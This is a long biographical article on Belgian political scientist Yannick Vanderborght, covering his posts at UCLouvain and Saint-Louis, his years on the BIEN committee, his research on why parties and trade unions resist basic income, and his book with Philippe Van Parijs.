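# Yannick Vanderborght: political scientist of basic income

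## Career, posts and institutions

Yannick Vanderborght is a Belgian political scientist who specialises in basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to every member of a society. He is a professor at UCLouvain Saint-Louis Bruxelles, the Brussels site of a French-speaking university whose main campus is in Louvain-la-Neuve. Since 2000 he has published on the politics of basic income, especially why parties and trade unions have so rarely adopted the idea. He wrote *Basic Income: A Radical Proposal for a Free Society and a Sane Economy* (2017) with the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs. His UCLouvain staff profile lists comparative politics, social policy, social history, unemployment, poverty and trade unions among his fields.

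### Basic income and two neighbouring schemes

Vanderborght's doctoral thesis compared political debates about three schemes that are easy to confuse: basic income, negative income tax and participation income.

BIEN, the Basic Income Earth Network, defines a basic income as a periodic cash payment to all individuals, with no means test and no work requirement. Two people who live together each receive the full amount. The payment stays the same whatever the recipient earns or owns, and people who neither have a job nor look for one also receive it. The definition does not set an amount, so it includes payments too low to live on alone, which people would receive alongside other benefits. Such a payment is usually called a partial basic income.

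A negative income tax also guarantees everyone a minimum income without requiring them to work, but the state withdraws the money gradually as earnings rise, until the recipient becomes a net taxpayer.

In an invented example, the guarantee is €600 a month and the rate is 50%. Under a basic income, someone who earns €800 receives the €600 and pays half of the earnings, €400, in tax, which leaves €1,000. Under a negative income tax, the same person pays no tax. The state subtracts half of the earnings from the €600 guarantee and sends the remaining €200, so the person again has €1,000. Under either scheme, someone who earns E has a final income of 600 + 0.5E. The break-even point is €1,200, where half of a person's earnings equals the guarantee.

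| Monthly earnings | Basic income: payment / tax | Negative income tax: payment / tax | Final income under either |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €600 / €0 | €600 / €0 | €600 |
| €800 | €600 / €400 | €200 / €0 | €1,000 |
| €1,200 | €600 / €600 | €0 / €0 | €1,200 |
| €2,000 | €600 / €1,000 | €0 / €400 | €1,600 |

For these four people, a basic income requires €2,400 in payments and €2,000 in taxes, while a negative income tax requires €800 in payments and €400 in taxes. Both have a net cost of €400, and each person ends up with the same amount of money under either scheme, but the basic income looks far more expensive because its gross cost is higher.

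In practice the two schemes differ in the order of events. A basic income arrives first and the tax comes later, whereas a negative income tax has to start from some knowledge of what a person earns. Someone who loses the €800 job still has the €600 coming under a basic income. Under a negative income tax, the tax office must learn of the loss before it can raise the payment from €200 to €600. Van Lancker, Laenen and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income in Belgium*, note that some scholars nevertheless treat the negative income tax as a type of basic income, one that takes the form of a refundable tax credit and not of a payment in advance. (Vanderborght is one of the four leaders of the research project behind that report.)

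Both schemes differ from ordinary social assistance. Vanderborght (2002), in *Basic Income in Belgium and the Netherlands*, described the Belgian minimum income of the time as a top-up that covered the difference between a claimant's resources and a ceiling, which was €583.66 a month for a single person in January 2002. If the ceiling is €600 and no earnings are exempt, a person who earns €400 ends up with €600, the same as a person who earns nothing. Under either scheme in the table, the person earning €400 would have €800.

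A participation income has no means test, but the recipient must do something socially useful, which need not be paid work. Caring for a relative would normally qualify. At the same €600, a manager on €2,000 a month and an unpaid carer would both receive the full sum, while someone who did nothing useful all month would receive nothing. The state would have to decide what counts as useful and find a way to check.

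### From the Hoover Chair to Saint-Louis

Vanderborght's earliest listed publications date from 2000. One is a chapter on Vivant, a Belgian party that had started the year before with basic income as its whole programme. In 2001 he wrote a long survey of the European debates for a research fund in Quebec.

By September 2002 Vanderborght was a research fellow of the FNRS, Belgium's National Fund for Scientific Research, and worked at UCLouvain's Hoover Chair of Economic and Social Ethics. He gave that affiliation on his paper about Belgium and the Netherlands for a BIEN congress in Geneva. The fellowship may well have begun earlier.

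Vanderborght received his doctorate on 4 March 2004. According to UCLouvain's *Formation 02-12*, a web page that carries his publication list, Michel Molitor and Philippe Van Parijs supervised his thesis, which examined the political feasibility of an unconditional minimum income in five OECD countries between 1970 and 2003. He stayed at the Hoover Chair afterwards, and the July 2004 draft of *Do Trade Unions Form an Obstacle to the Introduction of a Basic Income?* (2004) still lists him as an FNRS research fellow there.

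His move to Saint-Louis is harder to date. In January 2006 he was using the Hoover Chair as his address. He had joined Saint-Louis by 2009, when a report for the King Baudouin Foundation, a Belgian charitable foundation, gave his affiliation as "FUSL & Chaire Hoover". FUSL stands for Facultés universitaires Saint-Louis, the Brussels institution's name at the time. It is unclear when he became a professor, but he held the title by about 2018, when an older UCLouvain profile, *Yannick Vanderborght*, listed him as professor at the Université Saint-Louis – Bruxelles and guest professor at Louvain.

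He held both titles because Saint-Louis was then a separate university. It has since merged with UCLouvain. His publication list includes a talk at the "Université Saint-Louis, Bruxelles" in September 2017 and one at "UCLouvain Saint-Louis Bruxelles" in March 2024, so the name changed between those dates. Vanderborght's workplace stayed the same, as his older and current profiles both list room 5004 at 119 rue du Marais. Because of the merger, the current profile no longer lists the guest professorship.

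He belongs to CReSPo, the Research Centre in Political Science at Saint-Louis. In Brussels, according to UCLouvain's course list (*Enseignement*), he teaches Belgian political institutions, comparative politics, political sociology, and ethics and the economy. In Louvain-la-Neuve, he taught a course on comparative social protection systems with Laura Merla.

Vanderborght has also researched subjects other than basic income. With Abraham Franssen and others, he evaluated a first-jobs scheme for young people in Belgium's large cities (2008), then studied low-skilled young people stuck in unemployment (2009). He has lectured several times on whether the state should finance religion, using Belgium's Buddhists as the test case. In 2026 he published a chapter on Belgian social policy, with D. Dumont, B. Cantillon and others, in *The Oxford Handbook of Belgian Politics*.

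Vanderborght has kept a second affiliation with the Hoover Chair, which despite its name is a research centre with a number of members. It works on the ethical side of economic and social questions. It holds seminars, including the one in June 2017 at which Van Parijs and Vanderborght presented their book, and it houses BIEN's archive of early congress papers and pre-internet books and reports. In its biography, *Yannick Vanderborght*, the French journal platform Cairn.info writes that he "holds" the chair. This is almost certainly a misunderstanding of the name, since UCLouvain lists him as a member, as does the Green European Journal, which interviewed him in 2018. Cairn.info also prints "Kobe University" under his name as though it were his employer, but he held only visiting posts there.

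### Ten years on the BIEN committee

BIEN grew out of the same university. In 1983 three young Louvain researchers, including Van Parijs, formed a group to explore the idea of a universal income. They used the money from an essay prize to invite sixty people to a conference in Louvain-la-Neuve in September 1986, where the participants founded the Basic Income European Network. Van Parijs recounts this in a short history that BIEN published among the papers for its *General Assembly 2020* (2020). The network held congresses every second year until 2016 and has held them annually since. It also circulates news and research and recognises national networks as affiliates.

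BIEN's leading figures have mostly been open supporters of basic income, although the network describes itself as neutral between the arguments for and against it. When the International Monetary Fund told Namibia that it could not afford a basic income, the network's co-chair Guy Standing responded "Shame on them" in an editorial in BIEN's *NewsFlash 42, November 2006* (2006).

Vanderborght was then the network's newsletter editor. According to USBIG (2004), the American basic income network, members had elected him to the executive committee in Barcelona in September 2004, six months after his doctorate. The same assembly turned the European network into the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN). By then a quarter of its life members lived outside Europe, and Brazil had just passed a law committing it to introduce a basic income in stages. Van Parijs has recalled that his first reaction to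 the idea of a worldwide network was "Forget it". He thought the organisation was already overstretched and that basic income suited only countries with a developed welfare state. He changed his mind because of the Brazilian law and cheap email.

Van Parijs, the first editor of BIEN's newsletter, regarded it as the lifeline of the network. In the early years the work meant stapling and stamping each printed issue, but the newsletter was an electronic bulletin by the time Vanderborght took over. According to BIEN's *NewsFlash 37, January 2006* (2006), it went out every two months to more than 1,000 subscribers, and contributors sent their items to him at the Hoover Chair. The November 2006 issue has a long report on the Cape Town congress, a notice of Milton Friedman's death, a special section on the dividend that Alaska pays its residents, and the usual reviews of national debates and new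 publications. The job was useful to Vanderborght because he studied the politics of basic income across countries.

Members re-elected him in Cape Town in 2006. According to the minutes of BIEN's *General Assembly Meeting* (2010), they did so again in São Paulo in July 2010, unopposed and by acclamation. It is uncertain whether he held the post continuously through the Dublin assembly of 2008, though nothing suggests that he left it. At the Munich assembly in September 2012, Karl Widerquist took over the newsletter and Vanderborght became chair of regional coordination. According to the minutes of that assembly, he also spoke in support of the new Belgian network, whose founding meeting he and Van Parijs had attended, and the members recognised it. He did not attend the Montréal assembly in June 2014 and was not on the committee elected there (BIEN, 2014). He therefore served on the committee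 from September 2004 to June 2014, subject to the uncertainty about 2008. Former committee members automatically sit on BIEN's advisory board.

He gave papers at the network's congresses before and after those years. His 2002 paper in Geneva and his 2004 paper in Barcelona, on trade unions, came out of his research on political feasibility. In August 2018, he spoke in Tampere, Finland, about basic income and social investment, the approach to welfare that spends on skills, childcare and access to work.

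### Editing, and the connection with Japan

Several of the people he met on the BIEN committee became his co-editors. He is an associate editor of *Basic Income Studies*, an academic journal that began in 2006. BIEN gave it €1,200 a year to help with its early costs. Its first issue included his article on why trade unions oppose basic income. In 2013 he published *Basic Income: An Anthology of Contemporary Research*, a volume of just over 600 pages, with José Noguera, Widerquist and Jurgen De Wispelaere. The latter two had joined the committee with him in 2004.

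In 2014 Vanderborght published *Basic Income in Japan*, co-edited with Toru Yamamori, a social policy scholar who had been writing on basic income since 2002. Yamamori had become one of BIEN's regional coordinators in 2012, at the same election that put Vanderborght in charge of regional coordination. In a 2004 report, which USBIG reprinted, BIEN described Japan as "hardly" the most receptive of countries but noted the first signs of interest among academics. The book's subtitle, *Prospects for a Radical Idea in a Transforming Welfare State*, is close to the question Vanderborght had asked about other countries in his thesis. He wrote the introduction with Yamamori and a comparative chapter on feasibility with Yuki Sekine.

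Vanderborght's ties to Japan date back to at least 2010, when Hokkaido University published a chapter of his in Japanese. The Green European Journal dates his visiting professorships at Kobe University to 2014 and 2016. He returned to Kobe as a speaker in 2017, 2019 and 2023, and in May 2017 he also lectured on minimum income security in Japan at Kobe University's centre in Brussels. On the 2023 trip he also spoke at Doshisha University in Kyoto and at the University of Tokyo, where he asked whether basic income was an idea whose time had come "in Europe and Japan alike".

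## Research on the political chances of an unconditional income

Vanderborght's doctoral thesis examined the political feasibility of an unconditional income, by which he meant its chance of winning enough support from parties, unions, officials and voters for a government to adopt it. The 354-page thesis compared Belgium, Canada, France, Ireland and the Netherlands. None of these countries had introduced a basic income for all its citizens, so he was comparing failures, some of which had come much closer to success than others.

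Vanderborght included negative income tax and participation income because politicians who found a basic income too radical sometimes turned to one of them. The Dutch party GroenLinks (Green Left), for instance, settled on a modest negative income tax as a compromise between supporters and opponents of basic income within the party.

### Why the idea kept failing

In December 2000 the *Ottawa Citizen* reported that Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, wanted to leave his mark with a guaranteed annual income for everyone. The premier of Ontario objected that it could destroy people, policy experts called it far too expensive, and Chrétien quickly denied the report. Vanderborght's *Quelles sont les chances politiques de l'allocation universelle ?* (2002) treated the episode as typical of Canada. Two official bodies, one in Quebec and one in the federal Senate, had recommended a guaranteed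 income in 1971. The federal government then paid for a large experiment, but its encouraging official results did not appear until the early 1990s. Further reports revived the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, but nothing came of them.

The Dutch debate grew and shrank with unemployment and peaked in the mid-1980s, when at least a tenth of the workforce had no job. In 1985 the government's scientific advisory council, the WRR, proposed a partial basic income of about €200 a month and the abolition of the minimum wage. Nearly everyone attacked the plan, including supporters of a full basic income, who thought the amount far too low. In December 1994 two ministers, Hans Wijers and Gerrit Zalm, said in interviews that the country might move towards a basic income or a negative income tax. The prime minister, Wim Kok, refused to rule it out in the long term, but neither minister's party officially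 backed him and the government soon dropped the subject. Vanderborght thought that probably no other European government had ever considered the idea so seriously.

Almost all the officials Vanderborght met in Ottawa, Quebec City and The Hague told him that a basic income would cost too much. Some also doubted that anyone could predict the effects of such a large change, and the agencies that ran the existing programmes had jobs to protect. But he thought the main obstacle was moral. Many people believe in reciprocity, the principle that those who receive something from society should contribute if they can. Surveys in Western countries found broad support for public pensions and health care but much less for unemployment benefits and social assistance. Pensioners have paid in, and everyone expects to be old one day. In a 1993 Dutch survey, only 19% supported a partial basic income like the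 one the WRR had proposed.

Vanderborght also saw a dilemma for campaigners. They have to show that everyone benefits from the payment to make it popular, but to make it look affordable, they have to explain that richer people will pay it back in tax. It then looks like another benefit for the poor, the kind of programme voters trust least. He concluded that an unconditional income above the poverty line was extremely unlikely to be adopted in either country.

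The weak point in this argument is the step from public opinion to policy. Vanderborght assumed a fairly strong link between the two because parties need votes and officials share the majority's views. That is plausible, but most of his direct evidence comes from newspaper commentators and politicians, who were guessing at what voters would accept.

### Coding the cases

In a 2004 article, Vanderborght and Sakura Yamasaki applied qualitative comparative analysis to the political feasibility of basic income. The method suits studies with too few cases for ordinary statistics. The researcher chooses an outcome and a handful of conditions that might explain it, then codes each condition in each case as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Three conditions allow eight combinations, and five allow 32.

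The researcher then looks for conditions that make no difference. If the outcome occurs where A, B and C are all present, and also where A and B are present without C, then C is redundant and the explanation shortens to "A and B".

The article dealt with contradictory cases, which have identical codes but different outcomes. The Dutch debate is a simple example, although the coding below was invented for this report.

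| Case | High unemployment | Proposal from an official body | Presented as gradual | Ministers took up the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 1985 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Netherlands, 1994 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With only the first two conditions, the cases contradict each other, because both have high unemployment and an official proposal, yet ministers took up the idea only in 1994. The official proposal for the 1994 case was a 1992 report by the Central Planning Office, the government's forecasting agency. The third condition removes the contradiction, since the WRR had proposed overhauling the whole system, whereas Wijers spoke of moving very gradually.

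A researcher can also go back to the evidence and correct a code, or change the threshold between 0 and 1. But each added condition doubles the number of possible combinations. With few cases, every case soon has a combination of its own, and the researcher can no longer tell which conditions matter.

### Vivant

The businessman Roland Duchâtelet founded Vivant, Belgium's basic income party, in 1997, and it first stood in a general election in June 1999. Its programme, as Vanderborght described it, had three parts:

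- a basic income that varied with age, at €500 a month for adults between 25 and 64;
- no social security contributions and no income tax on the first €1,250 of monthly earnings, with a flat 50% tax above that;
- a higher value added tax to make up for the lost revenue.

Under these rules, someone who earned €2,000 a month would have paid €375 in income tax and received €500, for a total of €2,125. Income tax would have exceeded the basic income only for people who earned more than €2,250. The party expected prices to stay the same on average, because the higher sales tax would offset the fall in labour costs.

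Vivant put up huge posters in the main cities and handed out large numbers of leaflets. It won between 2% and 2.4% of the vote, making it the most successful party without a seat in the federal parliament. The campaign introduced basic income to people well outside the universities and the green parties.

Vivant's programme didn't win over other politicians. French-speaking newspapers called it simplistic and ultra-liberal, and the Flemish greens, who had supported a form of basic income since 1984, broke off contact with Duchâtelet, the party's founder. Vanderborght suspected that Vivant had even weakened supporters of basic income in other parties, since opponents could now point to a version that would have replaced much of the existing system. When the party held a large conference on basic income in January 2002, French-speaking newspapers joked that Vivant, which means "alive", was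 not dead.

### The back door

Most Belgian and Dutch supporters had by then given up on introducing a full basic income at once. Vanderborght explains why in his paper on the two countries. The idea had a reputation for being too radical. In Belgium, this reputation went back to the first manifesto of Van Parijs's Louvain group, the Charles Fourier Collective, which had proposed abolishing unemployment benefits, public pensions and the minimum wage. Critics also dismissed basic income as a scheme for intellectuals. Its supporters belonged to many parties and wanted it for different reasons, and one Green Left member of parliament compared it to a washing powder that works in any machine.

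Vanderborght thought supporters could overcome all these obstacles. A gradual reform would look less radical, academics have inspired many other policies, and having supporters in every party might even help in countries where coalitions govern. He was much less hopeful about overcoming the moral objection to paying people who could work but choose not to. Both governments were also tightening work requirements at the time. He therefore asked whether a basic income could arrive "through the back door", via measures that governments had introduced for other reasons.

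One possible route to a basic income led through participation income. Governments justified stricter benefit conditions by saying that everyone should take an active part in society, and supporters of basic income could reply that care and voluntary work count as taking part. Dutch law already allowed some exceptions to the work requirement. From 1996, municipalities could run projects in which long-term unemployed people did unpaid activities without having to look for a job. From 1999, some artists could receive a benefit for up to four years with no work requirement. A government might extend such exceptions into a general participation income, later find that checking everyone's activities cost more than it saved, and end up with a basic income if it stopped checking.

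The last step is doubtful, because a government that finds the checks expensive could just as well narrow the list of approved activities or abolish the payment. In May 2002, Vanderborght had written that Dutch proposals for a participation income had run into insurmountable difficulties every time, such as deciding how many hours of art should earn a month's income. Four months later, he called the same scheme one of the only feasible steps towards a true basic income. He may have thought it easier to pass than to administer, but it would be a poor first step if nobody could administer it.

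The other route was a Dutch tax reform. Until January 2001, every taxpayer could earn a certain amount tax-free, and a partner without earnings transferred this exemption to the partner who worked. The exemption was worth most to people in the highest tax bracket. The government then replaced it with an individual tax credit of the same value for everyone. A partner with no earnings could have the credit, about €1,500 a year, paid directly into a bank account.

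This was already a small negative income tax for one group. The Netherlands also had universal child benefits and a basic pension of about €869 a month for a single person. If the government raised the credit and extended it to everyone, it would cover the years between childhood and retirement.

The credit was still far from a basic income. It came to €125 a month, when social assistance for a single person was about €770, and people without jobs received it only if they had a working partner who paid tax. The reform was officially meant to encourage people to take jobs, so it gave the government no reason to increase a payment to people without them. Alexander de Roo, a Green Left member of the European Parliament, expected politicians to find the credit too small to affect the labour market and then see the case for a real basic income, but they could also have concluded that the credit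 was useless.

In 1993, as director of the Central Planning Office, Zalm recommended ending the transfer between partners as the first step towards a basic income. Later, as one of the ministers behind the reform, he told parliament that the credit was not even a small step towards one. Vanderborght took this denial as a possible sign that the option was still open. The denial is weak evidence, since a minister who had really dropped the idea would have said the same thing.

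Belgium's tax reform was more modest and directed its credit at low-paid workers, so it offered less scope for introducing a basic income indirectly. Vanderborght published versions of the study as a European University Institute working paper, *Universal Basic Income in Belgium and the Netherlands* (2004), and as a book chapter, *The Basic Income Guarantee in Europe* (2005).

### Why trade unions oppose basic income

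Belgian unions are much more powerful than Dutch ones, and Vanderborght thought this might partly explain why basic income had made less headway in Belgium. In the conference draft *Do Trade Unions Form an Obstacle*, Vanderborght (2004) first worked out what unions could gain or lose from it. He assumed a generous basic income that would replace means-tested minimum incomes and the bottom part of unemployment, invalidity and pension benefits. Earnings-related benefits would top it up to existing benefit levels.

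Unions would have good reasons to want a basic income. Strikers would have an income however long the strike lasted, and a union could collect part of it for its strike fund. Individual workers could afford to leave a bad job, so employers would have to offer better pay or conditions. Working part-time or taking a sabbatical would also be easier, which would free up work for others without a compulsory cut in hours. Van Parijs and the political theorist Robert van der Veen had argued in 1986 that a basic income could lead from capitalism to communism and end exploitation.

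Unions also have reasons to fear an unconditional income. Employers might cut wages because the state already covered part of their workers' living costs, and the minimum wage would then come under attack. Employers might also impose part-time or irregular work on people who didn't want it. If more people became self-employed or lived outside the labour market, unions would represent a smaller share of the population and paid work would lose some of its status. Finally, people who worked would be supporting people who chose not to, which critics regard as a form of exploitation.

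Much of this disagreement arises because the ability to quit gives an individual worker more power but doesn't necessarily strengthen the union that negotiates for them.

Vanderborght compared these arguments with what unions had said. In Belgium, where between 72% and 85% of workers belonged to a union according to the figures he used, the two largest confederations firmly opposed basic income. The Christian CSC had called the idea a "silly and worrying utopia" in the mid-1980s, and a report for its 2002 congress had a section entitled "No basic income". Officials of the socialist FGTB expected employers to answer every wage claim by telling unions to ask the state for a higher basic income. Unions also preferred that money be spent on people in need, and they feared that the state would use the payment as an excuse to cut social work and job-search support. Although they had opposed stricter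 rules for the unemployed, they would not accept a benefit with no conditions.

Canada's main union confederation condemned a royal commission's proposal for a partial basic income as neo-liberal in 1986. Quebec's unions were friendlier. One of them, the CSN, published a detailed study in *L'allocation universelle* (Aubry 1999), which Vanderborght considered balanced. Most of the Quebec union officials in the interviews he used approved of basic income on ethical grounds but would not campaign for it. They thought they were too weak to control the result and that a government would use the reform to dismantle existing benefits.

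Only the Netherlands had a union that campaigned for an unconditional income. In the 1980s the food workers' union, Voedingsbond FNV, published pamphlets and held workshops to persuade its members, but they never became very interested. The union's confederation did not support the campaign, which died out in the early 1990s. Almost 75% of the supporters within the union lived on benefits, while almost 75% of the opponents had paid work.

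Vanderborght concluded that institutions help explain why unions oppose a basic income. Belgian unions pay out unemployment benefits and help run a social security system funded by workers' contributions, whereas a basic income paid from taxes would shift power to the finance minister. Vanderborght also concluded that a basic income offers little to most union members, who have jobs and would have to help pay for people outside the labour market. The published article, *Why Trade Unions Oppose Basic Income* (2006), found unions "far from being natural allies" of the idea's supporters.

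The evidence for the first conclusion is suggestive, but it covers only three countries, which differ in many other ways. The interviews with Quebec officials and much of the Belgian material came from a master's thesis by Sabine Wernerus. Vanderborght added his own doctoral research and discussions with union officials at a Hoover Chair seminar in May 2004. He was writing partly for supporters of basic income, and advised them to start winning over union representatives, most of whom had never heard the arguments for it.

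### Belgian unions almost twenty years later

Geels, Mulayi and Laenen (2023), in *What's Not to Loathe?*, interviewed nine Belgian union leaders from the liberal confederation, the CGSLB, as well as the CSC and FGTB, between November 2022 and May 2023. All three confederations still opposed a basic income, for much the same reasons as before. They considered it unaffordable, wanted to improve the existing social security system, and worried about their own role in it. The FGTB's president thought that employers would subtract the basic income from wages.

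Several union leaders had become more hostile to the whole idea of a basic income because Georges-Louis Bouchez, president of the French-speaking liberal party, had proposed one that would replace most of the welfare system. Attitudes to work also varied more than Vanderborght's account suggests. One leader in the Christian union said that work takes up too much of people's lives, but opposed a basic income.

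The researchers also showed the leaders their 2021 survey, which included an extra large sample of union members. Members were more favourable to basic income than non-members. This counts against Vanderborght's second conclusion, since it makes it very unlikely that the leaders oppose the idea because their members reject it. It doesn't refute him, because members may favour a basic income in a survey and change their minds once they hear how it would affect their taxes and benefits, as several leaders predicted. Other surveys have found no consistent difference between union members and non-members.

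Later research gives more support to his first conclusion. Geels and colleagues found that the leaders were protecting their position in social security and paid little attention to the survey. Some leaders questioned its validity, and the FGTB's president responded by planning more training on the subject for union delegates. Geels and colleagues also cite a 2021 comparison by L. M. Cigna, which suggests that European unions are more open to basic income where they have less institutional power and the welfare state is weaker.

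This test was not fully independent. The interviews were part of BABEL, the project on basic income in Belgium that Vanderborght helped to lead and that BELSPO, the federal science policy office, financed. Geels worked at Vanderborght's research centre, and the paper acknowledges his comments. But the survey result counts against part of Vanderborght's argument, so there is little sign that the connection biased the paper in his favour.

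Vanderborght also spoke about basic income at the June 2017 national conference of SETCa-BBTK, the FGTB's union for white-collar workers, according to UCLouvain. The union's president objected in a March 2023 interview with Geels and colleagues that a basic income gives money "to people who do not need it".

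## The collaboration with Philippe Van Parijs

Vanderborght was initially sceptical of basic income. When Philippe Van Parijs interviewed him for a doctoral grant, he said he found "that whole basic income idea very unpromising". He got the grant anyway, perhaps because Van Parijs enjoys debate. Vanderborght told the story to *Times Higher Education*, which printed it in 2017 with Dorling's review of the two men's book, *Basic Income* (2017). He changed his mind as he studied the idea and discussed it with his supervisor.

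### From two articles to a Harvard book

Vanderborght and Van Parijs published two articles together in 2001, before Vanderborght had finished his thesis. *Assurance participation et revenu de participation* (2001) discussed two ways to redirect the "active welfare state", which tries to move people from benefits into work. One was a participation income. *From Euro-stipendium to Euro-dividend* (2001) replied to Schmitter and Bauer, who had proposed a modest European payment. Vanderborght and Van Parijs wanted to go straight to what Schmitter and Bauer saw as only a possible end point. Van Parijs later worked out a euro-dividend on his own, for example €200 a month for every resident, funded by a 20% value added tax.

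Their first book, *L'Allocation universelle* (2005), was a 122-page introduction in French, and a German edition came out the same year. They wrote *Basic Income, Globalization and Migration* (2010), a paper for a conference in Seoul, because most of the debate had treated countries as if they were closed. Vanderborght and the philosopher Axel Gosseries then edited a volume of essays for Van Parijs, *Arguing about justice* (2011).

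Vanderborght and Van Parijs had been thinking about an expanded English version of the French book since 2005, but only started working hard on it in early 2014. By the time Harvard University Press published *Basic Income* (2017), they had changed every sentence and added so much that Vanderborght called it an entirely different book. Marc-Antoine Authier translated it into French in 2019. A Russian edition followed, and a Moscow journal printed part of its first chapter as *Базовый доход* (2020).

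Vanderborght has said that he and Van Parijs rewrote all the chapters several times and checked every fact twice, but he has not said who drafted what. The order of their names doesn't indicate this either, because both orders they have used are alphabetical. Vanderborght comes first if the space in "Van Parijs" is ignored, as in 2001 and 2005, and Van Parijs comes first if it is counted, as in 2017.

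Vanderborght credits the book's central ethical argument to Van Parijs in *Surfer plutôt que travailler ?* (2019), a chapter he wrote alone. Van Parijs developed the argument in a 1991 article and in his book *Real Freedom for All* (1995), and the two of them later returned to it and clarified it. The title of the book's chapter on politics includes "the Back Door", a phrase Vanderborght had used in his 2002 paper on Belgium and the Netherlands. This suggests his influence but doesn't prove that he wrote the chapter.

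### Real freedom and unearned gifts

In the book, Van Parijs and Vanderborght judge institutions by real freedom, which is having both the legal right and the means to do what one might want to do. In their view, a just society gives as much of this freedom as possible to the people who have the least of it.

In *Basic income and the freedom to lead a good life*, which draws on the book's first chapter, Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2018) explain why this calls for an unconditional payment. People keep the money when they find work, so they can take a job that pays little but teaches them something, and they can refuse a bad job because they don't have to look for work to receive the payment. Van Parijs and Vanderborght think each freedom depends on the other. If the payment came with a duty to work, it would subsidise employers who offer terrible jobs, and if people lost it when they earned,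 it would be hush money for those shut out of work. Each adult also receives the payment individually, so a woman with low earnings has more say over household spending and can leave the household more easily.

The book justifies making some people pay for the freedom of others by arguing that much of what people earn is a gift. Today's workers did not create the natural resources, accumulated technology or social conventions that make their work so productive. They also benefit from these things very unequally, often by luck. Vanderborght's example is Chris Hughes, who became a multimillionaire because he shared a room at Harvard with Mark Zuckerberg and helped to found Facebook, which relied on an internet that neither of them had invented.

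Wages also contain gifts, because employers often pay more than it would take to fill a post. The excess is a rent that goes to whoever gets the job. In a reply to critics, *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019) wrote that the "bulk" of income in developed societies consists of such gifts and rents. Since nobody earned the gifts, nobody has a better claim to them than anyone else. The state can therefore tax incomes and pay everyone a fair share, including people who don't work.

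Robert van der Veen and Loek Groot, who are sympathetic critics, accept that incomes contain gifts but object to this way of taxing them. They argue that an unpleasant job contains less rent than a pleasant one at the same wage, so they would estimate the rent for each type of job separately. Van Parijs and Vanderborght prefer to pay everyone the highest sustainable basic income and let wages adjust, since people with a basic income can hold out for better pay. The state then avoids the hopeless task of calculating the rent in each type of job, but nobody checks whether a particular worker's tax takes only gifts.

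The highest sustainable level depends on how people respond to taxes. In the invented figures below, the whole revenue goes to the basic income.

| Tax rate | Average taxable income per month | Basic income per month |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | €2,500 | €1,000 |
| 50% | €2,200 | €1,100 |
| 60% | €1,700 | €1,020 |

Of these three rates, 50% is the best for someone who has nothing but the basic income. At 60%, people work and invest so much less that the payment falls. Those who work still end up with more of the gifts than those who don't. Van Parijs and Vanderborght justify this as necessary to keep the payment sustainable, not as something workers deserve. The limit is also partly ecological. The encyclopedia entry *Basic Income* (2022) points out that the resulting amount may be higher or lower than what people need to live on.

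Van Parijs and Vanderborght do not think all of a basic income has to be paid in cash. They ask how much of it people would want as free or cheap health care and education if they had no other income and did not know their own talents or state of health. They admit that this gives only rough guidelines.

### The surfers of Malibu

Van Parijs, who considers himself a follower of the American philosopher John Rawls, once suggested to Rawls that a basic income would fit his theory of justice. Rawls disagreed, as Allègre (2021) recounts in *Des parasites au paradis ?*. In a 1988 article, Rawls wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and are not entitled to public funds. Van Parijs answered with the 1991 article "Why Surfers Should Be Fed" and put a surfer on the cover of his 1995 book.

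Rawls's objection rests on reciprocity, which Vanderborght had found to be the main political obstacle in Canada and the Netherlands. Some of the book's replies are meant for people who accept that principle. Officials can't easily tell who is unable to work from who is unwilling, and a great deal of useful work, such as raising children, is unpaid. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski, in a 2017 review also titled *Basic Income*, found these replies powerful and repeated another, that nobody demands a contribution from the idle rich. But such arguments support only a modest basic income as a practical compromise, and don't justify paying the surfer.

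Van Parijs and Vanderborght distinguish two kinds of justice. Cooperative justice requires people in a joint project to share its burdens as well as its benefits. A man who eats the family dinner every night and never cooks or washes up violates it. Distributive justice concerns what everyone is entitled to before any such project begins, including a share of the gifts. A surfer who lives on his share takes nothing from the workers, and he will be poorer than they are.

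Van der Veen and Groot doubt that one can separate the two cleanly, because producing goods for the market is itself a form of cooperation. They also point out that the state could distribute the gifts as "basic wage packages", which combine an income with work that everyone is able to do. Van Parijs and Vanderborght accepted that their distinction needs refining and that the aim of giving the most freedom to those with least does not rule out wage packages, since each scheme offers some options that the other lacks. They still reject wage packages because they think the state should not favour one idea of a good life. In their view, tying income to work is no more justified than paying people according to how often they pray or jump on one foot.

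The comparison is weak, because work produces the money for the payment and jumping doesn't. Vanderborght gives a better answer in his solo chapter, where he writes that a basic income does need people to keep working, but that this is a reason to make work pay without imposing a duty to work. Whether that is enough depends on the gifts argument, because someone who sees national income mainly as the product of today's workers will still feel that the surfer is living off them.

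The authors know that many voters think this way. They say the public would need a "Gestalt switch", a complete change of view from reciprocity to unconditional entitlement. Until then, they would present basic income as a way to help people be active, and might accept a participation income as a first step, although they doubt it would be workable.

### The cost, and a partial first step

Van Parijs and Vanderborght suggest, for now, a basic income of a quarter of GDP per head. In 2014 that was about €700 a month in Germany and $1,100 in the United States. Children would receive less. The payment would replace existing benefits only up to its own amount, and people with higher benefits would keep the difference as a top-up, under the existing conditions.

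The savings on benefits would cover part of the cost. The authors would also abolish the tax-free allowance, so that income is taxed from the first euro, and high earners would pay more. They consider taxes on land, carbon and financial transactions too, but Zwolinski thinks these would fall far short. He calculated that paying about 250 million adults $12,316 a year, the American poverty line, would cost over $3 trillion, or almost three-quarters of the federal budget.

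But that is the gross cost, and much of it would come back in tax. The economist Marc Fleurbaey illustrated this in *Travailler, ou pas* (2017) with a basic income of €500. If someone who now receives €400 in social assistance paid €100 in tax, and someone who now pays €1,000 in tax paid €1,500, neither would gain or lose.

Fleurbaey supports a basic income mainly because it would automatically reach people who do not claim the benefits they are entitled to, without stigma or intrusive checks. For some benefits, he says, up to half of those entitled never claim. Reaching them would cost a significant amount of money.

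Van Parijs and Vanderborght go further and call the change from a means-tested to a universal payment "costless", in the sense that it only moves money around. They set aside any change in how much people work, which is what critics of the cost worry about. In their 2019 reply they are more careful. They accept that no experiment can show what a lifelong basic income would do to a whole economy, and conclude that countries should start low, closer to the 17% of GDP per head in Finland's experiment than to the 39% that Swiss campaigners suggested before their 2016 referendum. Where a quarter of GDP per head is €700, those percentages come to about €480 and €1,090.

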